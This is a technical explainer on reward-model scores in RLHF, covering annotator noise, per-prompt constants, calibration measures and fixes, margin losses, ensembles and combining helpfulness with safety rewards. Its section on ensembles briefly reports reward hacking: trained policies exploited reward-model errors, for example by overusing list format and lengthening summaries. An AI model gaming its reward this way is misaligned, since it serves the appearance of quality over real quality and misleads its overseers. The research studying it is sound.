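The training procedure stops the scores from growing. If gradient descent starts at a gap of d = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the gap is about 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000, so stopping early gives a smaller gap. Regularisation, a penalty on large values, also keeps the gap small. Adding (λ/2)d² to the loss gives a best gap of 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. These differences come entirely from the training settings, because the annotator cast the same single vote in every case.

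Contradictory votes prevent the divergence. If a model scores the preferred item 1 higher on nine pairs and 1 lower on a tenth, scaling up its scores lowers the loss on the nine but raises it on the tenth. The best multiplier c satisfies σ(c) = 0.9, so c ≈ 2.2.

Comparisons among a fixed set of options, each with its own score, form a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, the best-fitting scores are identifiable up to a constant if this graph is strongly connected, which means that one can follow the arrows from any option to any other. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the condition holds, and the best fit gives all three the same score. A dataset in which each response appears in only one comparison can never meet the condition, because no two arrows connect.

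Reward models avoid this problem by sharing information between responses. Suppose a model's only input is the length of each response, and 100 different pairs each contain one response that is 50 words longer than the other. If the longer response wins in 73 pairs, the model fits the same score gap, 0.99, to all 100. But a large network can distinguish the pairs. If it memorises all 100 labels, the data are separable again, and the scores grow until the penalty or the end of training stops them.

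Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the true reward gaps as the number of comparisons grows, if the true reward is smooth, preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, and the size and number of the network's weights are limited. These assumptions keep the network from memorising the comparisons. It is hard to tell from a reward model's training loss whether the model is closer to this ideal or to the single-pair case, because memorising also lowers the loss.

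### Pooling annotators with different noise

The logistic link may fail even with unlimited votes on each pair, because the votes come from different people. Suppose all annotators value the responses identically, but half have a noise scale of s = 2 and half have s = 0.25. For a true gap of 1, the noisy half picks the better response with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622 and the precise half with probability σ(4) = 0.982. The pooled rate is the average, 0.802. An analyst who assumes one logistic link with s = 1 computes a gap of log(0.802/0.198) = 1.40.

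| True gap | Noisy half | Precise half | Pooled rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.531 | 0.731 | 0.631 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.982 | 0.802 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.9997 | 0.865 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 2.76 |

True gaps of 1 and 2 are fitted as 1.40 and 1.86, a ratio of 1.33 instead of 2, so no single multiplier corrects all the fitted gaps. At small gaps, the precise annotators account for most of the change in the pooled rate, and the fitted gap is about twice the true one. At large gaps, the precise annotators are already unanimous, so only the noisy half's choices still change as the gap grows, and the fitted gap is too small.

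The fitted gaps also don't add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the pooled rates are 80.2% for A against B, 80.2% for B against C, and 86.5% for A against C. A rate of 80.2% corresponds to a fitted gap of 1.40, and two such gaps would imply 94.3% for A against C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on all three pairs gives gaps of 1.15, 1.15 and 2.30, which put A, B and C in the right order but predict incorrect rates of 75.9%, 75.9% and 90.9%.

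Kallus's result applies here because the pooled rate, 0.5 σ(d/2) + 0.5 σ(4d), depends only on the true gap d and increases with it. The rate is therefore a non-logistic link function, and with rich enough comparisons a developer could estimate it and recover the ratio of 2. But this requires the same mixture of annotators for every pair. If the noisy half labels mostly coding questions and the precise half mostly poems, no single link function applies to both, and the fitted gaps are too small for code and too large for poems. Recording who cast each vote would help, because a developer could then estimate a noise scale for each annotator.

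Annotators may also want different things. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, gives each annotator their own unobserved reward function, while reward learning fits a single function to the population's choice probabilities. If 60% of annotators always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the pooled votes give a reward gap of log(60/40) = 0.41. A population whose members all share the same weak, noisy preference for A could give the same gap. If the first group supplied 80% of the labels, the gap would be 1.39, even though no one's preferences had changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference". The score reflects how the sampling scheme, the model of the labels and the loss function together combine people's preferences.

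### Comparisons across prompts

The constants b(x) are free because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose two prompts each have responses with fitted scores of 1 and 0. If annotators also compare the better responses to the two prompts and prefer the first prompt's in 88% of votes, the gap between those responses' scores is 2. If the second prompt's scores stay at 1 and 0, the first prompt's must be 3 and 2. One such comparison, with enough votes, fixes the difference between two prompts' constants, so 999 comparisons that connect all 1,000 prompts in a dataset leave a single free constant. This is the situation in Theorem 3.9, where people compare trajectories with different starting states.

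Without cross-prompt comparisons, the network's architecture, starting weights and training procedure determine the per-prompt constant b(x) in a reward model's output. A model that scores responses by length alone cannot add a separate constant for each prompt, so its scores are comparable across prompts, but that comparability comes from the model's form and not from any vote.

Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in reward than responses to the same prompt, so annotators label cross-prompt pairs correctly more often. If rewards within a prompt and the prompts' average rewards both have a standard deviation of 1, the share of correct labels rises from 67% for same-prompt pairs to about 73% for cross-prompt pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that annotators label cross-prompt pairs at least as accurately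 on average as same-prompt pairs if rewards within each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with the same shape for every prompt, and if annotators' accuracy rises with the reward gap at a diminishing rate.

They tested this in simulations with 40,000 labels by pairing responses at random across prompts. Reward models trained on these pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. To find out why, they generated ten responses to each prompt and ranked them with the reward model that served as annotator. When they built each same-prompt pair from the two middle responses, training often failed to produce an informative reward model, and switching to cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When they used the best and worst responses instead, switching helped less but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had average reward gaps similar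 to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets would benefit from cross-prompt pairs.

These results support the argument about label quality but don't show that training on the comparisons recovered the correct b(x). The test was to pick the best of 500 responses to a given prompt, and adding a constant to all 500 scores doesn't change the pick. If the reward model that supplied the labels was trained only on same-prompt comparisons, its scores also contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and the labels would reflect those constants.

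With human annotators, the constants b(x) depend on the instructions. Annotators comparing a correct proof of a hard theorem with a correct answer to "What is the capital of France?" will pick the proof if they are told to judge which response is more impressive. If they are told to judge how close each response comes to the best possible answer to its prompt, they may split evenly. The two instructions can produce the same gaps within each prompt but very different values of b(x), so a developer who plans to apply one score threshold to all prompts must first decide which of these two qualities the threshold applies to.

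## Calibration: fitting the unit of the score

The unit of a reward model's scores depends partly on training settings, such as when the developer stopped training or how heavily the loss penalised large values. The developer can check whether the unit is right using votes the model was not trained on. A reward model is calibrated if, among all pairs where it predicts that the first response wins with probability near p, the first response wins about a fraction p of the votes. With the logistic link, a score gap of 2 between the responses gives a predicted probability of 0.881, so the first response should win about 88 of every 100 votes on pairs with that gap.

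In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early check of this kind for chatbots. They plotted reward models' accuracy on unseen comparisons against the score gap. The accuracy of a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning the higher-scoring response won more often than the curve predicted.

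### Two measures of calibration error

Suppose a developer collects one new vote on each of 200 pairs, and lists the higher-scoring response first. (The order must not depend on the votes. Many datasets store the chosen response first, and in that order the first response always wins.)

| Gap | Pairs | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.731 | 0.63 | 0.101 |
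| 2 | 100 | 0.881 | 0.75 | 0.131 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between the mean prediction and the observed win rate in each bin of predictions, weighted by the number of pairs in the bin. Here the two bins have equal weight, so the ECE is (0.101 + 0.131)/2 = 0.116. The model is overconfident by almost 12 percentage points on average.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For the pairs with a gap of 2, each of the 75 wins contributes (1 - 0.881)² = 0.014 and each of the 25 losses contributes 0.881² = 0.776, for an average of 0.205. The pairs with a gap of 1 average 0.243, so the overall score is 0.224.

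If a bin has prediction q and observed win rate f, its Brier score is

(q - f)² + f(1 - f).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second comes from the split in the votes and remains even if the prediction is exactly right. In the example, the second term averages 0.210, so better calibration could lower the Brier score by only 0.014.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) note in *Know What You Don't Know* that the Brier score usually stays above zero even for a calibrated model, and that the ECE can be zero for a model that makes the same prediction for every input. In the example, a model that always gave the higher-scoring response a 69% chance would have an ECE of zero, because 138 of the 200 higher-scoring responses won. This is the constant-error model again, which does not distinguish a gap of 1 from a gap of 2. Its Brier score is 0.214, better than the original model's but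 worse than the 0.210 that a calibrated model could reach with the same gaps.

The ECE also depends on how the pairs are binned. If the pairs with a gap of 1 had won 83% of the time and those with a gap of 2 had won 78%, two bins would give an ECE of 0.10, but a single bin would give almost zero because the two errors cancel. Small bins inflate the ECE through sampling noise. With 100 votes and a true win rate of 73%, the observed rate misses the true one by about 3.5 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would usually have a positive ECE.

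### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is to divide all scores by one positive number T, called the temperature. To bring the prediction for a gap of 2 down to 75%, T must satisfy

2/T = log(75/25) = 1.10,

which gives T = 1.82. A gap of 1 then becomes 0.55 and predicts 63.4%, close to the observed 63%. The ECE falls from 0.116 to 0.002 and the Brier score from 0.224 to 0.210.

With many different gaps, developers usually choose the T that maximises the likelihood of the new votes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

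sum over all pairs of d (y - σ(d/T)) = 0,

where d is the gap and y is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. The prediction errors, weighted by the gaps, have to cancel out. For the 200 pairs this gives T = 1.83.

A reward model trained to the minimum of the logistic loss already satisfies this condition with T = 1 on its training votes, if the network can freely rescale its output. A different T is needed when training stopped early, when a penalty held the scores down, or when the new votes differ from the old ones. A network that has memorised its training labels, for example, is overconfident on new pairs. T also depends on the annotators, and it doubles if the new annotators' noise scale is twice that of the original ones.

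Temperature scaling preserves every ranking and every ratio of gaps, so the model predicts the winner just as accurately. It has three main limits.

First, it can't correct the prompt-dependent shift b(x). The shift cancels in every comparison within a prompt, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on those comparisons whatever b(x) is.

Second, a single temperature T can't correct a link with the wrong shape. Suppose the higher-scoring response wins 70% of the time at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 4. Matching the first rate requires T = 1.18, and matching the second requires T = 2.01. Any value in between leaves the model underconfident at the smaller gap and overconfident at the larger one.

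Third, it can't correct errors that differ between groups of prompts or annotators. Suppose that at a gap of 2, the higher-scoring response wins 88% of votes on maths answers but only 62% on poems. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average is 75% and T = 1.82 makes the ECE zero, although every prediction is wrong by 13 points. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, give a similar example: a forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of situation, and it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, so the forecasts look right on average.

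### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression corrects the shape of the link by replacing it with a fitted curve. The developer sorts the new comparisons by gap and finds the increasing curve that best matches the votes, as Kallus's profiled method does during training. In the example with 70% at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 4, the curve passes through both figures. If the developer enters each pair in both orders, the two responses' probabilities add up to one.

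Fitting this more flexible curve requires more votes than fitting a single T, and the ends of the curve are especially unreliable. If the higher-scoring response wins all 20 comparisons with the largest gaps, the fitted probability at those gaps is 1, and a single later upset there would have an infinite logarithmic loss.

The new probabilities also have to be used with the new curve. Isotonic regression can learn the pooled annotators' vote shares from the earlier example, but if a developer converts those shares back into score gaps with the logistic link, the gaps again fail to add up, so no set of scores, one per response, can reproduce the shares through that link.

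Thies and colleagues observed a related problem in survey data. One of their datasets contains 602 people's rankings of 15 films, and another 170 people's rankings of six German political parties. They trained a separate classifier for every pair of options and calibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the classifier's output. This method had the best calibration on pairs of any they compared. The calibration became poor when they then fitted a single strength to each option under Luce's rule.

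### A temperature for each group

Group-specific temperatures address the third limit. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) train a reward model in which each comparison belongs to one or more groups, such as "justice and rights" or "empathy and helpfulness". The model predicts

P = σ((r1 - r2)/u),

where u is a temperature that the model learns for the group. If a comparison belongs to several groups, u is the average of their temperatures. Multiplying all the scores and all the temperatures by the same number changes nothing, so only the ratios between temperatures carry information. The scores also depend on the group, because the model adds a learned group-specific vector to its representation of each response.

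Parappan and Henao tested the model on about 169,000 human comparisons from Anthropic, released by Bai and colleagues, with labels for seven groups of values. Within each group, they sorted the predictions into ten bins and fitted a straight line to the observed win rates. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and a bias of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious.

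| Method | Accuracy | Slope: mean (spread across groups) | Bias: mean (spread across groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no groups | 61% | 1.13 (0.15) | -0.07 (0.07) |
| Group description added to the input | 61% | 1.20 (0.17) | 0.08 (0.05) |
| Separate output for each group | 63% | 0.96 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Group vectors and temperatures | 64% | 1.00 (0.06) | 0.00 (0.03) |

The spread, measured as the standard deviation across groups, falls from 0.15 with the method without groups to 0.06 with the full model, so the predictions are more evenly reliable. However, a separate output for each group achieves most of this improvement without temperatures. Parappan and Henao removed components of their method one at a time only on other datasets, which didn't involve comparing pairs, so the contribution of the temperatures is unknown. A developer who uses the model also has to know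 which group a new comparison belongs to.

### Losses with a margin

The repairs so far adjust the predictions to fit the votes. Other methods change the training loss so that σ(gap) no longer estimates a vote share at all. A margin loss subtracts a number m from the gap:

-log σ(r_chosen - r_rejected - m).

The chosen response must now lead by m before the loss falls to 0.69, the value that equal scores have without a margin. With the 73 to 27 vote from the first example and a margin of 1, the total loss is

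-73 log σ(d - 1) - 27 log σ(-d - 1),

where d is again the first response's lead. The minimum is at d = 1.64 instead of 0.99. Reading this gap through the usual link would give 84% for a response that 73% of annotators prefer.

| True vote share | Gap without margin | Gap with margin 1 | σ(gap with margin 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 67.5% |
| 73% | 0.99 | 1.64 | 83.8% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 98.0% |

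The margin multiplies the smallest gap in the table by 1.8 and the largest by 1.3, so no single temperature can undo it. But if every pair has the same margin, the correct vote share is still an increasing function of the gap:

P = (1 + exp(d - m))/(2 + exp(d - m) + exp(-d - m)).

The margin in effect changes the link. A developer can recover the vote shares with this formula, or with isotonic regression if training did not reach the minimum of the loss. If the margin varies from pair to pair, two pairs with the same vote share can have different gaps, so no single curve recovers the vote share for both.

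Developers vary the margin because some preferences are stronger than others. They often derive it from annotators' ratings, but Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue that people use rating scales inconsistently. They propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the loss is

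-log σ((r_A - r_B) - (r_C - r_D)).

The gap between C and D is the margin for A and B. The training algorithm treats this margin as a constant during each update because it could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

The logistic function in this loss compares two gaps, so σ(r_A - r_B) can't be read directly as a vote share. By the argument in Kallus's proof, knowing which gaps are larger can determine the ratios of all gaps if the responses are varied enough, but it can't determine their common multiplier, which temperature scaling estimates from votes.

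Chittepu and colleagues applied the idea to DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. They capped the margins because they found that these could grow without bound and make training unstable. Their main experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses already rated by language models, and they used the differences in ratings to decide which of two preferences was stronger. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on twice as many comparisons between preferences as individual preferences.

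Choosing these comparisons by pairing every preference with weaker ones gave the highest test accuracy, about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline, and did better than a version of DPO that used the true rating differences as margins. Pairing preferences at random gave lower accuracy, but the gaps correlated more closely with the rating differences. The first method classified more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones. Neither accuracy nor correlation measures calibration, because doubling every gap would leave both unchanged.

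### A scale for each pair

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give each training pair its own scale τ. The loss for a pair is

-τ log σ((r_chosen - r_rejected)/τ) + ρτ.

The algorithm chooses τ between a lower limit and an upper limit to minimise this loss, and ρ is a constant that the developer sets. Hong and colleagues work out the result for a single pair whose first response wins with probability p. The best gap is

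d = τ log(p/(1 - p)),

and τ is at its lower limit when annotators are divided and at its upper limit when they mostly agree. The boundary depends on ρ.

With limits of 0.1 and 5 and ρ = -0.5, the boundary is at a majority of about 80%. A 73% majority has a gap of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.10, and a 90% majority has a gap of 5 × 2.20 = 11. The ordinary loss would give gaps of 0.99 and 2.20, so the second gap is now about 110 times the first instead of 2.2 times. The logistic function converts the new gaps to 52% and 99.998%, so the model looks underconfident on the first pair and extremely overconfident on the second.

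Dividing each gap by its τ would restore the right probabilities, but new pairs have no τ. Hong and colleagues state that the scale is for training the reward, not for calibrating probabilities, and they discard it after training. They also point out that τ is larger for clear cases, whereas temperatures used for calibration are usually larger for uncertain ones.

The formula applies to each pair separately and can't hold for all pairs at once. If A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, the formula gives gaps of 0.11, 0.11 and 11. The first two gaps must add up to the third, so the fitted scores can't match all three.

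Hong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, generating the preferences from a known reward and repeating each run with ten random seeds. The first two columns show the true reward of the best policy that each loss produced. The last two show how often the corresponding reward model predicted the preferred behaviour.

| Robot | Return, ordinary loss | Return, adaptive scale | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, adaptive scale |
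|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 89.1% | 89.5% |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 92.1% | 91.4% |

The policies improved although the accuracy barely changed. The adaptive scale stretches large gaps and compresses small ones, and accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps. The experiment suggests that the gaps that best describe people's votes need not be the best for training a policy. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined the adaptive scale with DPO to train Llama-2 7B, an open language model, to summarise posts and answer users' queries. With the language model Claude 2 as judge, the adaptive version beat the starting model more often than ordinary DPO did, while its preference accuracy was comparable. However, the adaptive method had more settings to tune.

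### Preferred and correct responses

Calibration always refers to a particular outcome. A preference probability of 0.73 means that 73% of votes go to the first response, not that the first response has a 73% chance of being correct. Annotators may prefer a well-written proof with a hidden error. Both responses may also be right or both wrong, so their probabilities of correctness need not add up to one, as the two preference probabilities must.

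A model can therefore be well calibrated to people's votes but badly calibrated to correctness. Suppose that on each of 100 pairs, 73% of people prefer the correct response to an incorrect one. A model that predicts these vote shares perfectly gives every correct response a probability of 0.73. If a benchmark labels the correct response as the winner in all 100 pairs, the model's ECE is 0.27. Temperature scaling on these labels would push T towards zero, because more extreme predictions would always fit them better.

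This distinction affects how to read the experiment by Thies and colleagues on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model scores four responses to a prompt, of which one is correct. They took the models on the leaderboard that developers had trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and turned each set of four scores into four probabilities. They then pooled the predictions for all prompts and positions and computed the ECE with ten equally wide bins. (They left out one category of prompts, which can have several correct answers.)

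Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Calibration correlated most closely with results on safety and detecting off-topic answers, and least with results on mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more a matter of degree in the first two categories, whereas in mathematics a small error can ruin an answer.

The way ECE is calculated could explain some of this correlation. If a model's score gaps are so large that its top-scoring response gets a probability of almost 1 and the others almost 0, its ECE is half its error rate. Such a model has an ECE of 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. At the other extreme, a model that gives every response a probability of 1/4 has an ECE of zero. Fitting a temperature to each model before the comparison would help separate the unit of its scores from the quality of its ranking.

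The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four raw scores, as if the scores were strengths. Models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss output log strengths, which need to be exponentiated first. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and -1 would give "probabilities" of 1, 0.5, 0 and -0.5, whereas exponentiating first gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The paper exponentiates network outputs elsewhere, so the formula may be shorthand. If the experiment used it literally, adding an arbitrary constant to a model's scores would change the ECE, but changing their unit would not.

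*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measures calibration against another outcome, absolute quality. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the probability that one response beats another is the probability that its rating is higher. A second version also trains on responses labelled bad, normal or good, and these labels steer the ratings towards 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9 respectively. To test calibration, the researchers grouped the ratings into these three tiers and compared the predictions with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

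| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy on RewardBench | ECE for quality tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Trained to predict ratings from preferences | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Also trained on quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The improvement is large, but it concerns the tier of a single response, so it doesn't show that the model predicts vote shares well. Testing that would first require adjusting the pairwise formula for ties, because it counts only strictly higher ratings as wins. If two responses are each equally likely to receive any of the nine ratings, each wins with probability 4/9 and they tie with probability 1/9. The quality labels also add information that comparisons within a prompt lack, because they place responses to different prompts on one scale.

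For some purposes, developers need a probability of correctness. Park and colleagues study process reward models, which score unfinished solutions to mathematical problems. They interpret the score as the probability that a given language model will reach the correct answer from that point. If this probability is p and the attempts are independent, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

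log(1 - C)/log(1 - p),

rounded up. For C = 0.99, this is 7 attempts if p = 0.5 and 44 if p = 0.1. A reward model that reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.1 would stop after 7 attempts, which succeed at least once only 52% of the time.

To check the scores, Park and colleagues had each language model complete the same partial solution many times and counted the correct answers. The reward models' scores were usually too high, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. For R1-Qwen-7B, the ECE on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 0.51.

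Temperature scaling and isotonic regression worked when a reward model consistently overestimated, but they typically failed on the AIME problems. Both methods apply the same correction to every prediction with the same score, whatever the problem. Park and colleagues instead retrained the output layer to predict a range for the success probability from the problem and the partial solution. This reduced the ECE in the AIME example to 0.07.

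The better estimates also helped in choosing how many attempts to make. On 500 mathematics problems, a small Llama model answered 48% correctly when it always made 64 attempts and the reward model picked one. When the number of attempts was based on the original scores, the model made about one per problem and answered 23% correctly. With the recalibrated scores, it used 64% of the full number of attempts and answered 46% correctly.

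## Comparing scores across prompts, reward models and leaderboards

After temperature scaling, the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses can be read as a predicted split of votes, but only if both responses answer the same prompt. In practice, people also discard every response below a fixed score, average the outputs of several reward models, and compare chatbots by their ratings on public leaderboards. Each of these comparisons needs scores with a common zero, a common unit or both.

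### Thresholds across prompts

If one response scores 3 and a response to another prompt scores 1, we can't tell which is better. Each vote compares two responses to the same prompt, so the votes don't determine b(x), the constant added to every score for prompt x.

| Prompt | Response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a tax rule | first | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| Explain a tax rule | second | 0.5 | -1.5 |
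| Write a limerick | first | -0.5 | 1.5 |
| Write a limerick | second | -1.5 | 0.5 |

Model B scores each tax explanation 2 points lower than Model A does, and each limerick 2 points higher. Both models predict that 73% of annotators prefer the first response to each prompt, so votes between responses to the same prompt don't favour either model. But if a developer keeps only responses that score above 0, they will keep only the two tax explanations using Model A and only the two limericks using Model B.

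Adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards doesn't change which response to a prompt scores highest. It also doesn't affect a comparison of two policies by their average score on the same prompts, since both averages shift by the same amount. The comparison fails if the policies answer different prompts. Keeping the top 10% of all responses in a dataset is also risky, because it favours prompts with a large constant.

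*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open chat models, nevertheless defends the use of single scores. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the paper reports that the reward models' scores were well calibrated to human judgement overall. This evidence is relevant because ratings, unlike votes between responses to the same prompt, share one scale across prompts. If scores rise with ratings across many prompts, the per-prompt constants are probably not large compared with the differences in quality. But a few prompts could still have large constants despite the overall trend, and on those prompts a fixed threshold would pass or reject the wrong responses.

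### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. A cautious developer might take the minimum of their scores, so that a response scores highly only if every model gives it a high score. Suppose three models score responses A and B to the same prompt. Models 1 and 2 score A higher, and Model 3 scores B slightly higher.

| | A | B | Higher score |
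|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | A |
| Model 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | B |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.0 | A |
| Mean | 1.43 | 0.57 | A |
| Minimum, with Model 3 shifted by -5 | -4.2 | -3.8 | B |
| Mean, with Model 3 shifted by -5 | -0.23 | -1.10 | A |
| Mean, with Model 3 multiplied by 10 | 3.83 | 4.17 | B |

After the shift, Model 3 always gives the lowest score, so the other two models no longer affect the minimum. A's mean score is still 0.87 higher than B's, because the shift lowers both means equally. Another cautious rule, which subtracts the standard deviation of the models' scores from their mean, ranks A higher before the shift but B slightly higher afterwards.

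The mean is vulnerable to the multiplier instead. Once Model 3's scores are ten times as large, its small preference for B outweighs the other two models' clear preference for A. Comparing Model 3's predictions with actual votes can reveal the multiplier but not the shift, because the model now predicts a 98% majority for B where it used to predict 60%. If the constants vary from prompt to prompt, the minimum may also match a different model's scores on each prompt.

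### Fixing the zero and the unit

Developers have several repairs available, and each fixes something different.

| Repair | Prompt constant b(x) | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a reference response's score | removed | unchanged |
| Penalise non-zero averages in training | removed approximately | unchanged |
| Standardise over the whole dataset | only its overall average removed | overall spread set to 1 |
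| Standardise within each prompt | removed | each prompt's spread set to 1 |
| Convert to win probability against a reference | removed | runs from 0 to 1, correct only if calibrated |

If we take the second response to each prompt as the reference, Models A and B both give scores of 1 and 0 for both prompts, so the threshold now gives the same results for both models. A score above 0 means "better than the reference", which is only as useful as the reference itself. If the reference is an expert's answer for the tax prompt and a refusal for the limerick prompt, the same threshold is strict for the first and lenient for the second. An error in the reference's score also shifts the scores of all other responses to that prompt.

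Standardising means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Doing this over a whole dataset gives every ensemble member the same average and spread, but Model A and Model B already share both and still pass opposite responses. Standardising within each prompt does remove b(x), but it also loses information about the size of the gaps. Scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 become -1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0, 3 and 6. A gap that predicted a 52% majority is now the same size as one that predicted 95%.

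Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the zero during training. They point out that the minimum and the median of an ensemble are meaningless if its members choose different constants, and they penalise the sum of the two scores in each training pair:

-log σ(r_chosen - r_rejected) + η(r_chosen + r_rejected)²,

where η is a small positive number. (The paper writes the objective as a quantity to maximise but prints the penalty with a plus sign. It has to be a minus, or training would push the sums away from zero.) To see why the penalty is harmless, write the two scores as m + d/2 and m - d/2. The gap is d and the sum is 2m, so the penalty is 4ηm². It does not depend on the gap, and the votes do not depend on m, so even a small η is enough to bring m to zero.

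Centring puts zero at the midpoint of the two scores in each training pair. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two poor answers to another are both centred on zero, so a threshold across prompts remains unreliable. But taking the minimum or median of an ensemble's scores requires its members to share a zero, and they do because they train on the same pairs. On new prompts, they share it only as far as the centring generalises.

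### How much ensembles help

Eisenstein and colleagues then tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned every copy five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group, the models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when picking the best of 16 new responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for answers by a helpful assistant.

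For the summaries, the researchers sampled several candidates per post, kept the one with the highest score, and used a larger reward model to judge whether it beat the starting policy's summary. At the largest of the three sizes, a single reward model had an average win rate of 85.3%. Averaging five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. The mean, which is the rule least sensitive to shifts, usually performed at or near the top, and the minimum did worse overall, although differences between the rules were mostly small.

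Giving the reward models in an ensemble a common zero doesn't correct errors that they all share. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long. Every reward model scored these features highly, so neither the mean nor the minimum score revealed the problem.

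Later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute or are more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs in which several output layers share one network, designs that average the parameters of separately trained models, and mixture-of-experts models, which route an input to specialised parts of a network. The scale problem can recur in these designs. If several linear output layers read the same features, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores, so a layer with weights ten times as large still dominates. In a mixture of experts, a constant added to one expert's score cancels between responses to the same prompt if the weight given to that expert depends only on the prompt. If that weight also depends on the response, the constant affects the ranking. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that best practices for training reward models are "not strongly established" and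 depend on the application.

### Combining helpfulness and safety

The members of an ensemble estimate the same quality, but developers also combine reward models for different qualities, where a common unit is harder to define. Even if a helpfulness model and a safety model are both calibrated, a gap of 1 in either means only that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. This level of agreement doesn't measure how much the difference matters, since annotators may agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference in helpfulness and split over a serious question of safety.

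Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, convert each score into the logarithm of its win probability against a reference response:

u = log σ(r - r_ref).

Subtracting the reference is essential here because log σ is curved, so adding a constant to every score would otherwise change the gaps between the transformed scores. Without a reference, log σ maps scores of 1 and 0 to -0.31 and -0.69, a gap of 0.38. Adding 3 to both scores first reduces the gap to 0.03.

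Wang and colleagues add up the converted scores. If a response's chance of beating the helpfulness reference is independent of its chance of beating the safety reference, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that it beats both. In their example, one response beats each reference 90% of the time. Another beats the helpfulness reference 45% of the time and the safety reference 99% of the time. Both responses have raw scores that add up to 4.39, because the second response's outstanding safety compensates for its mediocre helpfulness. But the first response has a 0.81 probability of beating both references and the second has 0.45, so the first gets a higher total converted score.

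For safety, Wang and colleagues use variations of "I can't answer that" as references. A refusal would be too easy to beat on helpfulness, so there they instead sample 64 responses to each prompt and estimate the score that 85% of responses fall below. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, adding the converted scores gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than adding the raw ones, at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. They used another reward model as the judge, so the result doesn't directly show what people would prefer.

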